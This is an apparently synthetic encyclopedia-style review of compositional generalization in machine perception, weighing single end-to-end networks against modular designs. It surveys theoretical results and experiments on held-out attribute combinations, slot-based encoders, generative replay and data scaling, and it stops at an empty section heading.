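# Compositional generalization in machine perception: single end-to-end networks and modular alternatives

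## The question, and what monolithic and modular mean

In machine perception, compositional generalization is a vision system's ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. A system trained only on red cubes and blue spheres shows this ability if it recognizes a blue cube. Researchers disagree about what produces it. Some expect it from one large network, given enough data, while others want to divide perception into parts that match the structure of scenes. Much of the evidence depends instead on which combinations the training data contain.

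*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) gives a formal version of the definition. Each factor, such as color or shape, has a finite set of values. If the sets for two factors are C₁ and C₂, the possible combinations form a grid, C₁ × C₂. Training images come from some cells of the grid. To test generalization, the network has to name both values correctly in images from the remaining cells, the held-out combinations, which the experimenter keeps out of training. Every value occurs somewhere in training, so these images contain no unfamiliar values. Test images from the training cells are in-distribution, and test images from the held-out cells are out-of-distribution. Combination coverage is the share of the grid that appears in training.

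Ordinary test accuracy covers only combinations that appeared in training, so it can be a very misleading guide to performance on new ones. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on three-by-three grids of attribute values, with six of the nine combinations in training. Accuracy on those six was close to 100%. The network's accuracy at reading colored digits dropped by around 78% on the three held-out combinations.

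Extrapolation is a different problem, in which the test includes a value outside the range covered in training. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested composition and extrapolation separately in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. If a network trains on small hearts and large squares, a large heart tests composition. If all its training shapes were small or medium, any large shape tests extrapolation. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered pictures of one object in a colored room, the networks mostly handled composition but failed at extrapolation, predicting values close to the training average. They did much worse at both on photographs of real objects on a robot arm.

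Shapes3D has one picture for each combination of its six factors, so even a randomly chosen test picture is a new six-way combination. The composition test is harder because it removes a whole corner of the grid of combinations from training, so certain values never occur together there. Anyone claiming compositional generalization therefore has to specify which pairings were missing from training.

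Linguists and cognitive scientists use some related terms. In *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) distinguish systematicity, which means recombining known parts ("red" and "car" into "red car"), from productivity, which means handling expressions longer than any in training. In vision, productivity would mean handling a scene with more objects than any training scene. Most visual tests measure systematicity.

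### Counting the combinations

Suppose that six factors describe an object and each factor has ten values. There are 10⁶, or a million, possible objects, but only 6 × 10 = 60 values to learn. A seventh factor raises the first number to ten million and the second to 70. With two objects in the scene, the six-factor world already allows 10¹² ordered pairs. A system that needs an example of each combination can't keep up with this growth, while a system that learns the sixty parts and a rule for combining them hardly notices it. (Sixty is the optimistic figure. It assumes that each value contributes in the same way whatever its partners are, and melted cheese doesn't look much like a melted candle.)

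Even large datasets miss many combinations. Uselis and colleagues tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a very large public collection of images with text, and found most of the table empty. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occurred. The text doesn't mention every property an image shows, so the real gaps are probably somewhat smaller. Adding images also doesn't necessarily add combinations. In one of their experiments, the training set grew from 7,500 images to 30,000 but still contained only three of nine combinations.

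### How a system is built and how it is trained

In a monolithic network, all parameters serve every input, and no part is assigned to a particular factor, object or subtask. A modular network has parts that handle different factors, objects or subtasks and can be recombined. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes such designs in terms of the modules, a routing function that selects which modules run on a given input, and an aggregation function that merges their outputs. The module layout is the choice of modules and the connections between them. An engineer can fix the layout by hand or let the network learn it.

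Pfeiffer and colleagues treat the training method as a separate choice from whether a network is modular, though writers often confuse the two. End-to-end training means training all parts of a system together, from input to final output. Both modular and monolithic networks can be trained this way.

Work on self-driving cars has plenty of examples of the confusion. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) presents an end-to-end system as one in which a single learned module replaces the usual several, which would make "modular end-to-end" a contradiction. But *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses that very phrase, for systems whose perception, prediction and planning parts all learn under one shared objective. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "overloaded" and note that many influential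 end-to-end systems keep a good deal of internal structure. Their examples, together with one from older neural-network research, fill all four cells of a table:

| | Trained end to end | Trained part by part |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | PilotNet, which maps camera images straight to steering | Deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time |
| Modular | UniAD, with parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all organized around the final plan | The traditional driving pipeline, with perception, prediction, planning and control as separate subsystems |

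*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes two problems with systems in the bottom-left cell. The first is that a module's role exists only in the designer's intention. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the final error, and nothing makes the part labeled "color" deal with color. The second is that modules can interfere with each other's training. In the paper's experiment, each module only had to pass on one of ten symbols through a bottleneck of four units, which a single module learned easily. Each added module made training take roughly ten times longer, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs hit the limit of a billion gradient computations without solving the task. The task was deliberately artificial, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

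### Forms and degrees of modularity

Designers have divided perception in several ways. Some use one module per subtask. To answer whether a picture has more cubes than spheres, for example, one module finds objects of a given shape, another counts them and a third compares the counts. Others use one module per factor, such as one network for shape and another for color, or a separate representation for each object. The coarsest approach connects whole models that were trained separately, such as an object detector and a language model.

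An encoder maps an image to an internal representation, usually a list of numbers called a vector, and a decoder maps a representation back to an image. An object-centric representation gives each object its own vector, called a slot. A dense representation has one vector for each patch of the image and doesn't assign vectors to objects.

Modularity also comes in degrees. Pfeiffer and colleagues count a network as modular even if it combines modules with parameters that every input shares. In mixture-of-experts models, a common case, a router sends each input to a few of many "experts", and all inputs share the rest of the network.

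Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate function, either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a network with fairly modular wiring can have almost no functional specialization. Separate function can also arise without separate wiring. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested recurrent networks with no built-in modules for double dissociations, a neuroscience test in which disabling one part harms task A but spares task B, and disabling another part does the opposite. Their dissociation index was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons. When the parts were directions in the network's activity, which any number of neurons can share, the index rose to 0.37 after a rotation of the axes and to 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. The two tasks had no computation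 in common, which probably makes them an easy case, but the finding means that "monolithic" is safe only as a description of how someone built a network, not of what has formed inside it.

### Where the dispute comes from

The argument began over human thought in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked the proposal that the mind is, at the level of psychology, a network of simple connected units. Their main evidence was that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a huge phrase book might understand one and not the other, because each entry can be memorized separately, but this never happens with real speakers. We would expect this if sentences and thoughts are built from parts that can fill different roles,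 and it would be hard to explain otherwise. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that mental representations have parts, and that the networks of their day, which didn't operate on structured representations, were the wrong theory of the mind.

They accepted that a network might implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a computer program. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, states the resulting challenge as a dilemma in which a network theory either can't explain systematicity and is inadequate, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so is no alternative to one. Defenders of networks replied that a network can operate on distributed representations directly, without first extracting symbols from them, and some denied that human thought is as systematic as the challenge assumes.

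The second horn of the dilemma is not a problem for someone building a vision system, because a network that implements symbol-like processing and recognizes blue cubes is a success. The phrase-book worry from 1988 still applies, since a network may store its training combinations one by one and be unable to handle new ones.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a form of this worry specific to scenes with several objects. Binding means keeping track of which property belongs to which object. If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple next to a green pear activates all four. A green apple next to a red pear does the same, so the rest of the network can't tell the two scenes apart. A separate unit for every pairing (red-apple, green-pear) would remove the ambiguity, but red apples and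 red pears would no longer share a code for red, which would bring back the problem of the million combinations.

Greff and colleagues split the problem into segregation (dividing raw input into objects), representation (keeping the information about each object separate) and composition (using the objects to build new inferences). The simplest method they discuss for representation is to give each object its own vector, called a slot. All slots use the same format, so red has the same code in every slot. The feature map of an ordinary convolutional network already does some of this, since it has a separate vector for each location, but an object that moves may change slots.

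A scene with a blue cube beside a red sphere raises the binding problem, because a model must match each color to the right shape. Uselis and colleagues used pictures of single objects for the sake of control, which avoids this problem, so success on those pictures doesn't show that a model can handle scenes with several objects.

### The positions

The most demanding view is that structure must be built in. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, want designers to aim for abstraction explicitly instead of hoping that it comes with size. They cite analyses in which a monolithic network needs more examples as the effective dimension of its input grows, whereas a modular network can need only a constant number if its modules match the real structure of the task. Some person or procedure has to find that match. Their paper is mostly about language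 models, for which they propose knowledge graphs and groups of small specialist models, so it applies to vision by analogy. Greff and colleagues hold the milder view that the designer should supply helpful inductive biases (preferences for some solutions over others that come from the architecture or training method) and let symbol-like processing emerge through learning. Du and Kaelbling similarly argue for combining several models instead of relying on one.

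*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) provides the best formal support. It proves that data from any set of object arrangements cannot determine the behavior of an unseen arrangement without added assumptions. In the paper's example, each car in the training scenes responds to at most one traffic signal. Two rules then fit the data equally well: the car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk" to pedestrians, or it brakes if an odd number of them do. In a new scene with two such signals, both showing "walk", and nobody crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. More one-signal scenes would not show which rule is correct. This is a strong result, but it applies to every learner, including modular ones. It shows that some assumption has to come from outside the data, and a monolithic network's inductive bias might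 supply a good one.

The second position, that scale is enough, relies on that possibility. Its defenders, among them Redhardt and colleagues, hold that a large monolithic network can find the structure of scenes by itself, given enough data and parameters. The obvious argument for this is the record of large models, including vision-language models, which train on images and text together. Examples are CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and chatbots that accept images. Another argument is that modular designs have weaknesses. Glasmachers, who argues for modular training, concedes that a designer who divides the problem wrongly makes it harder. Guan and colleagues describe how perception modules in traditional driving pipelines optimize detection scores that have little to do with planning, and pass on simplified descriptions that discard information from the sensors. A single network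 doesn't lose information this way because it has no such interfaces between modules.

Uselis and colleagues hold the third position, that scale works only with the right coverage of combinations. In their experiments, accuracy on held-out combinations stayed 60 to 80% lower even with up to four times as many images of the same few combinations. Training the same standard network on more combinations did help, without any added modules. At high coverage, the network's internal vectors became close to linearly factored, meaning the vector for "blue cube" is roughly a vector for "blue" plus a vector for "cube". Belova and colleagues accept that coverage can matter more than size, so the first and third positions are closer than they look.

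The difficulty for the coverage view is that a network may need to see a large share of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues found clearly additive structure only when training included more than about 75% of them. For two factors with ten values each, that is 75 combinations, which is easy to collect. For six such factors, it would be 750,000. Whether a network would need that many is unknown, because the study varied only two factors at a time.

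## What theory says about generalizing to unseen combinations

If a network has to see most combinations before it can handle the rest, it cannot feasibly learn to handle scenes with many factors. Theorists have therefore looked for assumptions that let a learner generalize from far fewer combinations. An early argument came from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, they compared two designs for self-driving cars: a single network trained on pairs of sensor input and driving command, and a system of modules that detect vehicles, find lanes and choose maneuvers. They concluded that the single network can need exponentially more examples. The modular system is also built and tested part by part, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of modularity.

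### Testing the parts instead of the whole

The argument centers on testing a finished system, which should take less data than training one. Suppose a carmaker accepts failures on a fraction ε of inputs and wants to know whether the true rate is ε or 2ε. Even at 2ε, a failure occurs only about once every 1/(2ε) examples, so a tester with far fewer examples will probably see no failures at either rate and can't tell the two rates apart. Any test of the whole system therefore needs on the order of 1/ε examples, or about a billion if the accepted rate is one failure in a billion.

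Modules help when an accident requires several things to go wrong together, such as the camera and the radar both missing a vehicle. If the failures were independent, their joint probability would be the product of their separate probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow some dependence by assuming that each failure is at most c times as likely as usual once the others have happened. In their example, c is 1.1 and three failures each have a probability of about one in a million, so the probability of all three together is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Around ten million examples can show that each failure rate is no more than a few in a million, which gives engineers a bound on the joint probability that no feasible test of the whole system could provide.

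The benefit of a second sensor depends on c. If fog blinds the camera and the radar together, one failure makes the other nearly certain, c is close to a million, and the second sensor adds almost nothing. Measuring c is also impractical. Two independent one-in-a-million failures coincide about once in 10¹² examples, so confirming their independence would require the enormous sample that the argument was supposed to avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend a similar assumption. They expect a detector to miss vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than others, because near vehicles are easier to see and strange ones are more often at the roadside. But a strange vehicle can also be in a dangerous position, such as an overturned truck lying across the lane.

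Their bound for the whole car is twice the sum of the modules' failure rates plus the probability that the car fails even though every module worked. They give a sudden tire explosion as an example of such a failure and assume this last term is close to zero. The term could be large if the designer divided the problem badly, for instance if the modules report every object correctly but none reports the thing that matters. The analysis also assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the examples used for measurement. In a new combination of weather, road and vehicle, the separate failure rates and c can all change.

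Later work on step-by-step reasoning in language models suggests a smaller advantage for learning from intermediate results. The learner has to reproduce T repeated applications of one unknown function, and sees either every step or only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) showed that with final answers only, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to T, and that some problems do require this many. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proved that for a broad range of functions, the number doesn't have to grow with T if the learner sees every step. Learning from final answers can also be computationally hard. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that this is true even for repeated linear classifiers under standard assumptions, although learning a single step can be easy.

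End-to-end learning isn't always harder, though. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* also constructs a family of functions that all produce the same output after two steps. A learner needs no examples to predict that output, but learning the single step can require arbitrarily many, depending on the size of the family. Similarly, a vision network that only has to detect whether a room contains an animal doesn't need to tell a caribou from a rhinoceros.

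### Why some assumption is unavoidable

These results all count examples from the same distribution the system will be tested on. When some combinations are held out, the difficulty in Ejaz and Bareinboim's traffic-signal example returns. For example, two drawing programs might produce identical pictures of red cubes, red spheres and blue spheres, but when given "blue cube", one draws a blue cube and the other draws a green cone.

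The learner therefore has to rule out some programs in advance. It needs a class of image generators in which any two members that agree on the training combinations also agree on all the others. Addition gives the simplest class of this kind. If a picture is the sum of a contribution from the color and a contribution from the shape, then

blue cube = blue sphere + red cube − red sphere,

and the three familiar pictures determine the fourth. With two factors of ten values each, one row and one column of the grid are enough, or 19 combinations out of 100. With six factors, 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 combinations determine all million. Compared with the 750,000 combinations that 75% coverage would mean, that gives a rough idea of how much a learner saves if it knows the rule of combination and doesn't have to discover it.

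Objects in real pictures don't add together in this way. A cube in front of a sphere replaces the sphere's pixels where the two overlap, and a theory of vision has to account for this occlusion.

### When the rule of combination is known

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, worked out how far the reasoning extends to parts that hide one another. Their running example is a picture of two simple shapes, called sprites, each with a position, shape, size and color. One function, φ₁, draws the first sprite on its own canvas from its properties z₁, and φ₂ does the same for the second. A composition function C then lays one canvas over the other:

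f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)).

They prove that if a model with the same C reproduces every training picture exactly, it also reproduces every new combination. The training data must meet two main conditions. Every setting of each sprite has to occur somewhere, though not with every setting of the other, and the pictures have to vary enough to reveal all of each sprite. If the front sprite always covers the left half of the one behind it, the model can't learn what that half looks like. The remaining conditions are that the functions are smooth and that the model already draws each sprite correctly at one starting configuration.

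In the proof, the training pictures determine the rate at which a sprite's drawing changes with its position or color. Adding up these small changes from the starting configuration gives the complete drawing function for that sprite, regardless of which sprite it is paired with.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that C is known. Any image generator fits the formula, because C could be the whole generator and the φ functions could pass their inputs through unchanged. For objects in a scene, "nearer things cover farther things" is a reasonable guess at C. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that for something like language, a model would have to learn C.

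Their experiment compares a modular design with a monolithic one. Both models received the properties of two sprites and had to draw the picture. The modular model had a network for each sprite and a fixed overlay rule, while the monolithic model was a single network with the same total number of parameters. When trained on a random sample of all combinations, the modular and monolithic models scored 0.957 and 0.931 on R², which measures how much of the variation in the pictures a model reproduces (1 is perfect). For the main test, the models were trained on combinations in which one sprite stayed in a fixed configuration while the other varied. (The front sprite had two such configurations, so that each part of the sprite behind it was visible at least once.) The monolithic model still scored 0.948 on the training combinations, but it scored −0.500 over the whole range of combinations, which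 is worse than always drawing the average picture. The modular model scored 0.951 over the whole range.

Breaking the conditions had roughly the predicted effects. When some positions of a sprite never occurred in training, the modular model's errors rose at exactly those positions. When both sprites always had similar positions, so that part of the rear one stayed hidden, the score over all combinations fell to 0.589, with large differences between runs. But a version with transparent canvases reached 0.979, even though no training set can satisfy the visibility condition for that overlay rule. So the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary for generalization.

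This is a strong result for modularity, but the setup favored the modular model. The designers gave that model the correct overlay rule and specified which inputs belonged to which sprite. Both models also generated pictures from properties, whereas a vision system has to infer properties from pictures.

### Why the reverse direction is harder

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) take up this reverse problem in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* They describe a scene by K slots, z₁ to z_K, each a short vector for one concept such as an animal or a background. An unknown generator f turns the slots into an image. A system perceives the scene if it recovers the slots from the image, in any order and in any consistent code. A generative method learns a decoder that imitates f, then finds the slots by inverting the decoder. A non-generative method learns an encoder that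 maps images straight to slots. Generative methods often contain an encoder too, but they still find the slots by inverting the decoder.

Their generators have the form

f(z) = f¹(z₁) + … + f^K(z_K) + a polynomial in the entries of z.

Each slot's own contribution can be arbitrarily complicated, but the polynomial limits interactions between slots to a chosen degree n. At n = 1, the slots' contributions only add. In the stricter case n = 0, each pixel depends on a single slot, so objects don't overlap. An earlier theorem from the same group shows that generators of this form pass the test for a usable class, which is that any two that agree on the training combinations, up to the order and coding of the slots, also agree on the unseen ones. Roughly, this works because a polynomial's values on a small region determine its values everywhere.

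A designer can build this form into a decoder directly, with one network per slot, a sum, and learned coefficients for the polynomial, or add a penalty during training. At n = 1, for example, changing the animal must not alter the effect of changing the background, so the decoder's mixed second derivatives must be zero. The designer can enforce this on combinations that never occurred in training, because the decoder's inputs are slots and the possible inputs are all the ways of combining them.

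If an image had only as many numbers as the scene description, the inverse of f would also have derivatives with a recognizable pattern, and a penalty could enforce that pattern in an encoder. But real images have far more pixels than the scene has properties, so they occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays. Theorem 3.2 in the paper covers the case where the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of scene variables. Given any image, and almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives for the encoder at that image, some generator of the permitted form has an inverse with exactly those derivatives. So no universal rule about an encoder's first and second derivatives can separate good encoders from bad ones. For a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the theorem applies to scenes with up to 53 variables, and a rougher count of equations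 in the appendix suggests that the real limit is above 500.

The pattern still holds in directions that run along the surface of real images. But to enforce it for penguins in deserts, a designer would have to know how that surface curves around such images, and the training set has none. Brady and colleagues conclude that explicit constraints on an encoder are generally infeasible.

They also examine whether a suitable architecture could be enough without a penalty. Suppose a family of encoders contains the inverse of every additive generator and the sum of any two of its members. In the simpler case with equal numbers of pixels and scene variables, they prove that such a family can approximate every continuous function, so restricting the encoder to that family doesn't usefully favor the right answer. Infinitely wide networks satisfy the assumption about sums, but networks of fixed size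 don't, so this part of the argument is less secure than the part about derivatives.

The theorem rules out a general recipe for constraining an encoder, but a particular encoder may still learn the right function because of how gradient descent behaves or what it learned in earlier training. Ordinary networks also have enough capacity, since Redhardt and colleagues prove that they can represent whole families of compositional tasks compactly. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry doesn't establish better generalization in practice. They also softened their title, from the statement *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* in the December 2025 preprint to a question in the version for ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

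### Search and replay

A decoder only maps slots to images, so inverting it takes some work. An encoder can learn the inverse for training combinations by training together with the decoder until the decoded image matches the original. Brady and colleagues use two methods for unseen combinations.

Gradient-based search works on one test image at a time. The encoder first estimates the slots, the decoder generates an image from them, and the program measures how much this image differs from the test image. The program then adjusts the slots slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process for several hundred steps. For example, if the training data had no penguins in deserts, the encoder may represent the background of such a photograph as snow. The decoder then generates a white background where the photograph is yellow, and the correction moves the background slot toward sand.

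Generative replay happens before testing. The program shuffles slots from training images into new combinations, and the decoder renders them as images. The encoder then trains on these images, with the slots that produced them as the correct answers. This raises combination coverage without new photographs, provided that the decoder renders the new combinations correctly.

Search is slow. At the reported speed of 215 milliseconds per step for 32 images, 750 steps take about 160 seconds, or five seconds per image. Replay takes about 170 milliseconds per training step for 15,000 steps, after which the encoder runs at its normal speed.

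### Penguins in the desert

The experiments use PUG, a set of computer-generated photorealistic pictures whose contents the researchers know fully. Each picture shows one or two animals, from 32 kinds, against one of 10 backgrounds. Brady and colleagues divided the 43,520 pictures in three ways, holding out certain pairings of animal and background, of animal and texture (a blue elephant, say), or of two animals. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels for a picture were right.

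All the encoders had two stages. A vision transformer, a standard network for images, produced one vector per image patch, and a second stage gathered these into three slots. For the second stage the researchers used either another transformer or Slot Attention, a module in which slots compete for parts of the image. Some encoders learned from labels, others by reconstructing pictures with a decoder. Trained from scratch, every one scored at least 99.8% on the training combinations. Accuracy on held-out combinations, without search or replay, was as follows:

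| Slot stage and training | Animal and background | Animal and texture | Two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, labels | 0.002% | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| Transformer, labels | 0.008% | 64.8% | 95.9% |
| Transformer, reconstruction | 7.9% | 56.3% | 99.9% |

The lowest figure is less than one correct picture in 32,000. Random guessing among the 32 × 32 × 10 labels would do a little better, at about 0.01%, so the encoders were probably misreading new scenes as pairings from their training data. The scoring exaggerates the failure to an unknown degree, because an encoder that named both animals correctly but always got the background wrong would also score zero.

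In the right-hand column, the animals never overlap. This is the case n = 0, where each pixel depends on one slot and the encoder's task has a simpler structure. Ordinary encoders handled it almost perfectly. Coverage also differed between the tests, with the training set holding about 26% of the pictures in the background test, 63% in the texture test and 50% in the two-animal test. Low coverage may explain part of the sharp drop in performance on backgrounds, but it can't explain why two animals were easier than textures despite lower coverage. The amount of interaction between the parts therefore seems to matter separately from coverage.

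On the background test, replay raised the accuracy of the model trained by reconstruction from 7.9% to 83.4% on held-out combinations, and search raised it further. Replay wasn't available for textures because the slots divided scenes into objects and backgrounds. An elephant and its color shared a slot, so shuffling slots could never produce a blue elephant. A module layout only helps a model recombine the parts of a scene that it puts in separate modules. Search still gave a clear improvement on textures.

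Pretraining helped encoders that had no decoder. Brady and colleagues replaced the first stage with networks that other groups had trained on large image collections. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, improved accuracy on new animal-background pairings, and networks with much larger training sets, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, improved it further. The trend was similar but weaker for textures. This fits the view that scale can substitute for explicit structure, though it requires more data. But the networks also differed in architecture and training method, and a web-scale collection may well contain some of the pairings that the experiment held out, so the trend can't be attributed to scale alone.

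### Does this favor modular networks?

The systems that scored 7.9% and 83.4% both used slots, so the jump between them doesn't show that modular perception is better. The experiment compares systems that invert a decoder with systems that don't. If anything, it counts against the idea that giving each object its own vector is enough for compositional generalization, since the encoder that scored only 0.002% had Slot Attention, one of the best-known object-centric modules.

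Two smaller experiments in the appendix address the question more directly. In the first, the researchers removed the decoder's penalty on interactions between slots and let image patches influence one another. With replay, this more flexible decoder reached 78.5%, compared with 83.4% for the constrained one. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the structure that the theory calls for, although both decoders still worked from slots.

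The second experiment replaced the slots with a single undivided vector of the same total size. The two models had similar accuracy on held-out combinations before search, but search improved the slot-based model much more. This is the best evidence in the paper for modular representations, but the undivided model also used convolutional networks while the slot-based model used transformers, so the slots may not explain the whole difference. The researchers compared the models using search but not replay, which needs separate slots to shuffle. Being able to use replay is a practical advantage of modularity that the theory doesn't address.

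The theory also leaves out some common features of photographs. Its generators have to be invertible, but when one object heavily overlaps another, the image loses information about the object behind. Complex shadows and reflections may not fit a polynomial. The experiments only approximate the required form, because enforcing it exactly doesn't scale.

### Sharing parts between similar concepts

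Polynomials are a poor way to describe an interaction such as a bird eating. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow much freer interactions by describing an image with several levels of concepts. They argue that someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can imagine it after seeing a chicken do so, because both birds have beaks and the relevant interaction is between beak and rice. In their model, high-level concepts such as "peacock" produce lower-level ones such as "beak" and "colorful tail", which eventually produce the image. A separate function, which can take almost any form, determines each variable from the higher-level variables that directly affect it (its parents).

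Their theorem's condition for handling a new combination is that, for every variable, the values its parents take in that combination must lie within the range they took in some training combination. The training combination can be different for each variable. If the new combination is a peacock eating, for example, the pecking can be learned from pictures of chickens eating and the tail from other pictures of peacocks.

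Under this condition, training still has to cover the combinations of values that each variable's parents can take, but not every combination of all the variables. If a variable has two parents with ten values each, that means 100 combinations. With six such parents, the number is back to a million. A learner needs to see fewer combinations when each variable has fewer parents, so Kong and colleagues expect sparse hierarchies to generalize best. This also suggests why a network might need a large share of the grid in one task and a small share in another.

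A learner would still have to find the hierarchy. Kong and colleagues prove that pairs of images and text determine the variables and their connections, apart from the order of variables within a level, if several conditions hold. The image must preserve all the information in the hierarchy, variables on the same level can't influence each other directly, and changes at a higher level must affect the variables below in sufficiently different ways, as when a change of face alters eyes and noses differently. This is difficult to check on real photographs because nobody knows the true hierarchy.

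Kong and colleagues' experiments on image generation support the theorem only loosely. They adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. In their version, early steps follow the whole prompt and later steps follow descriptions of individual parts, while a penalty keeps those parts from overlapping. On 1,065 complex prompts it scored 79.3, compared with 63.2 for the original and 74.9 for the best other system tested. It also had a different text encoder and training data with detailed local descriptions, which could account for much of the improvement.

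Removing the overlap penalty is a more specific test of sparsity, and the results were mixed. Without the penalty, the score for overall properties of the image fell from 85.8 to 83.1, but the score for relations between objects, where the theory would suggest the penalty helps, rose slightly from 86.8 to 87.1. A version with 4.8 billion parameters scored 84.9, almost the same as FLUX-schnell, a large generator without the added hierarchy, which scored 84.8. The benchmark doesn't separate prompts with combinations seen in training from prompts with unseen ones, so even clearly better scores would have been weak evidence of generalization to unseen combinations.

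## Experiments that scale networks without built-in modules

The guarantees for constrained decoders don't cover an ordinary network that learns from examples with no structure built in, so only experiments can show how such a network handles new combinations. Two studies from 2025 increased different things and got results that mostly agree, although their titles suggest opposite answers. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that more data and larger networks were enough. Uselis and colleagues found that even four times as many images left most of the problem unsolved.

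### More tasks

Redhardt and colleagues used families of tasks in which each task combines up to K of the family's M modules, so the number of tasks grows on the order of M^K. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three. The modules are parts of the tasks, not of the network that learns them. That network was a multilayer perceptron, a simple standard design in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

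In the main family, which the researchers call the hyperteacher, each module is a matrix of random weights, Θ. To create a task, a program picks some modules, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and adds up the matrices. The sum supplies the weights of a small network that turns 16 input numbers, x, into 16 output numbers:

f(x) = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + z₃Θ₃x).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. The perceptron receives x and a description of the task, but not the matrices, and has to predict the output. The researchers tested the perceptron on tasks they had kept out of training.

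Scores on the held-out tasks rose with the number of training tasks, whether the extra tasks came from more modules, larger combinations or a smaller held-out share. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so networks needed to train on a smaller share of the tasks as the total grew. Larger networks also did better when they had enough training tasks, even though they have more capacity to memorize those tasks.

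At M = 16 and K = 3, the held-out R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six kinds of task description. It was 1.00 when the description listed the modules and their strengths, mixed that list by a fixed rotation, or put it into words. It was 0.97 when the description was only a set of example inputs and outputs, from which the perceptron had to infer the modules involved. In a second family of tasks, the perceptron had to choose the best moves in a small grid world for a given mix of preferences. It was right on 92% of held-out cases with simple descriptions and on 82 to 84% with scrambled ones.

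Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a perceptron can imitate any hyperteacher to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons. Storing every task separately would take a number of neurons that grows exponentially. In their construction, the first layer adds up the matrices in the right proportions, which is easy because weighted sums are what a layer of neurons computes anyway. The next layers multiply the result by x. Neurons can't multiply two numbers directly, but the identity

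ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

reduces multiplication to squaring, and a row of ReLU units can approximate a square with short straight segments. How many segments it needs depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of modules.

The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. The compactness also depends on hyperteacher modules combining by addition, which is a simple rule. Parts of a picture that hide one another, or operations that a network has to carry out in order, don't combine this way.

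### More images, or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues describe each of their experiments by two numbers, n and k. Each of two factors has n values, and each value appears in training with exactly k values of the other factor, so combination coverage is k/n. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch and chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations. Selecting on test data is normally against the rules, but here it favored the networks, which makes their failures more convincing.

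The experiment with four times as many images used n = 3 and k = 1, so each color appeared with only one shape. If every red object in training is a cube, a network can learn to call something red because it is a cube, and more images of red cubes won't correct the mistake. Failure was therefore very likely. A more informative version used MPI3D, the photographs of objects on a robot arm, with n = 3 and k = 2. Each color then appeared with two shapes, but adding images of the same six combinations still didn't help.

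The networks' accuracy rarely fell sharply on both factors at once. With k = 2, accuracy on at least one factor in every dataset dropped by only 3 to 17%, while accuracy on others fell much further. A likely explanation is that the network learned the easier factor properly and then used it as a clue to the harder one.

Wider coverage improved accuracy on unseen pairs. On colored digits, with 60,000 training images at each level, accuracy rose from 66.0% at 40% coverage to 95.1% at 80%. But on FunnySprites, a set of irregular shapes created for the study, accuracy was only 80.1% at 92% coverage, so the coverage needed varies by task. Changing the architecture made little difference on the digits, where a vision transformer reached 71.0% at 40% coverage and 94.5% at 80%. On FunnySprites its accuracy was 66.0%, and doubling its training images to 120,000 lowered this to 57.3%.

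Adding more values to each factor also improved accuracy, even when each value kept the same number of partners. With k fixed at 2, raising n from 4 to 10 lowers coverage from 50% to 20%, yet networks generalized better on the larger grids. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the percentage of the grid that appears in training. A shortcut such as "red means cube or sphere" may be easy to learn for a few colors but harder for many.

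### Which combinations are missing

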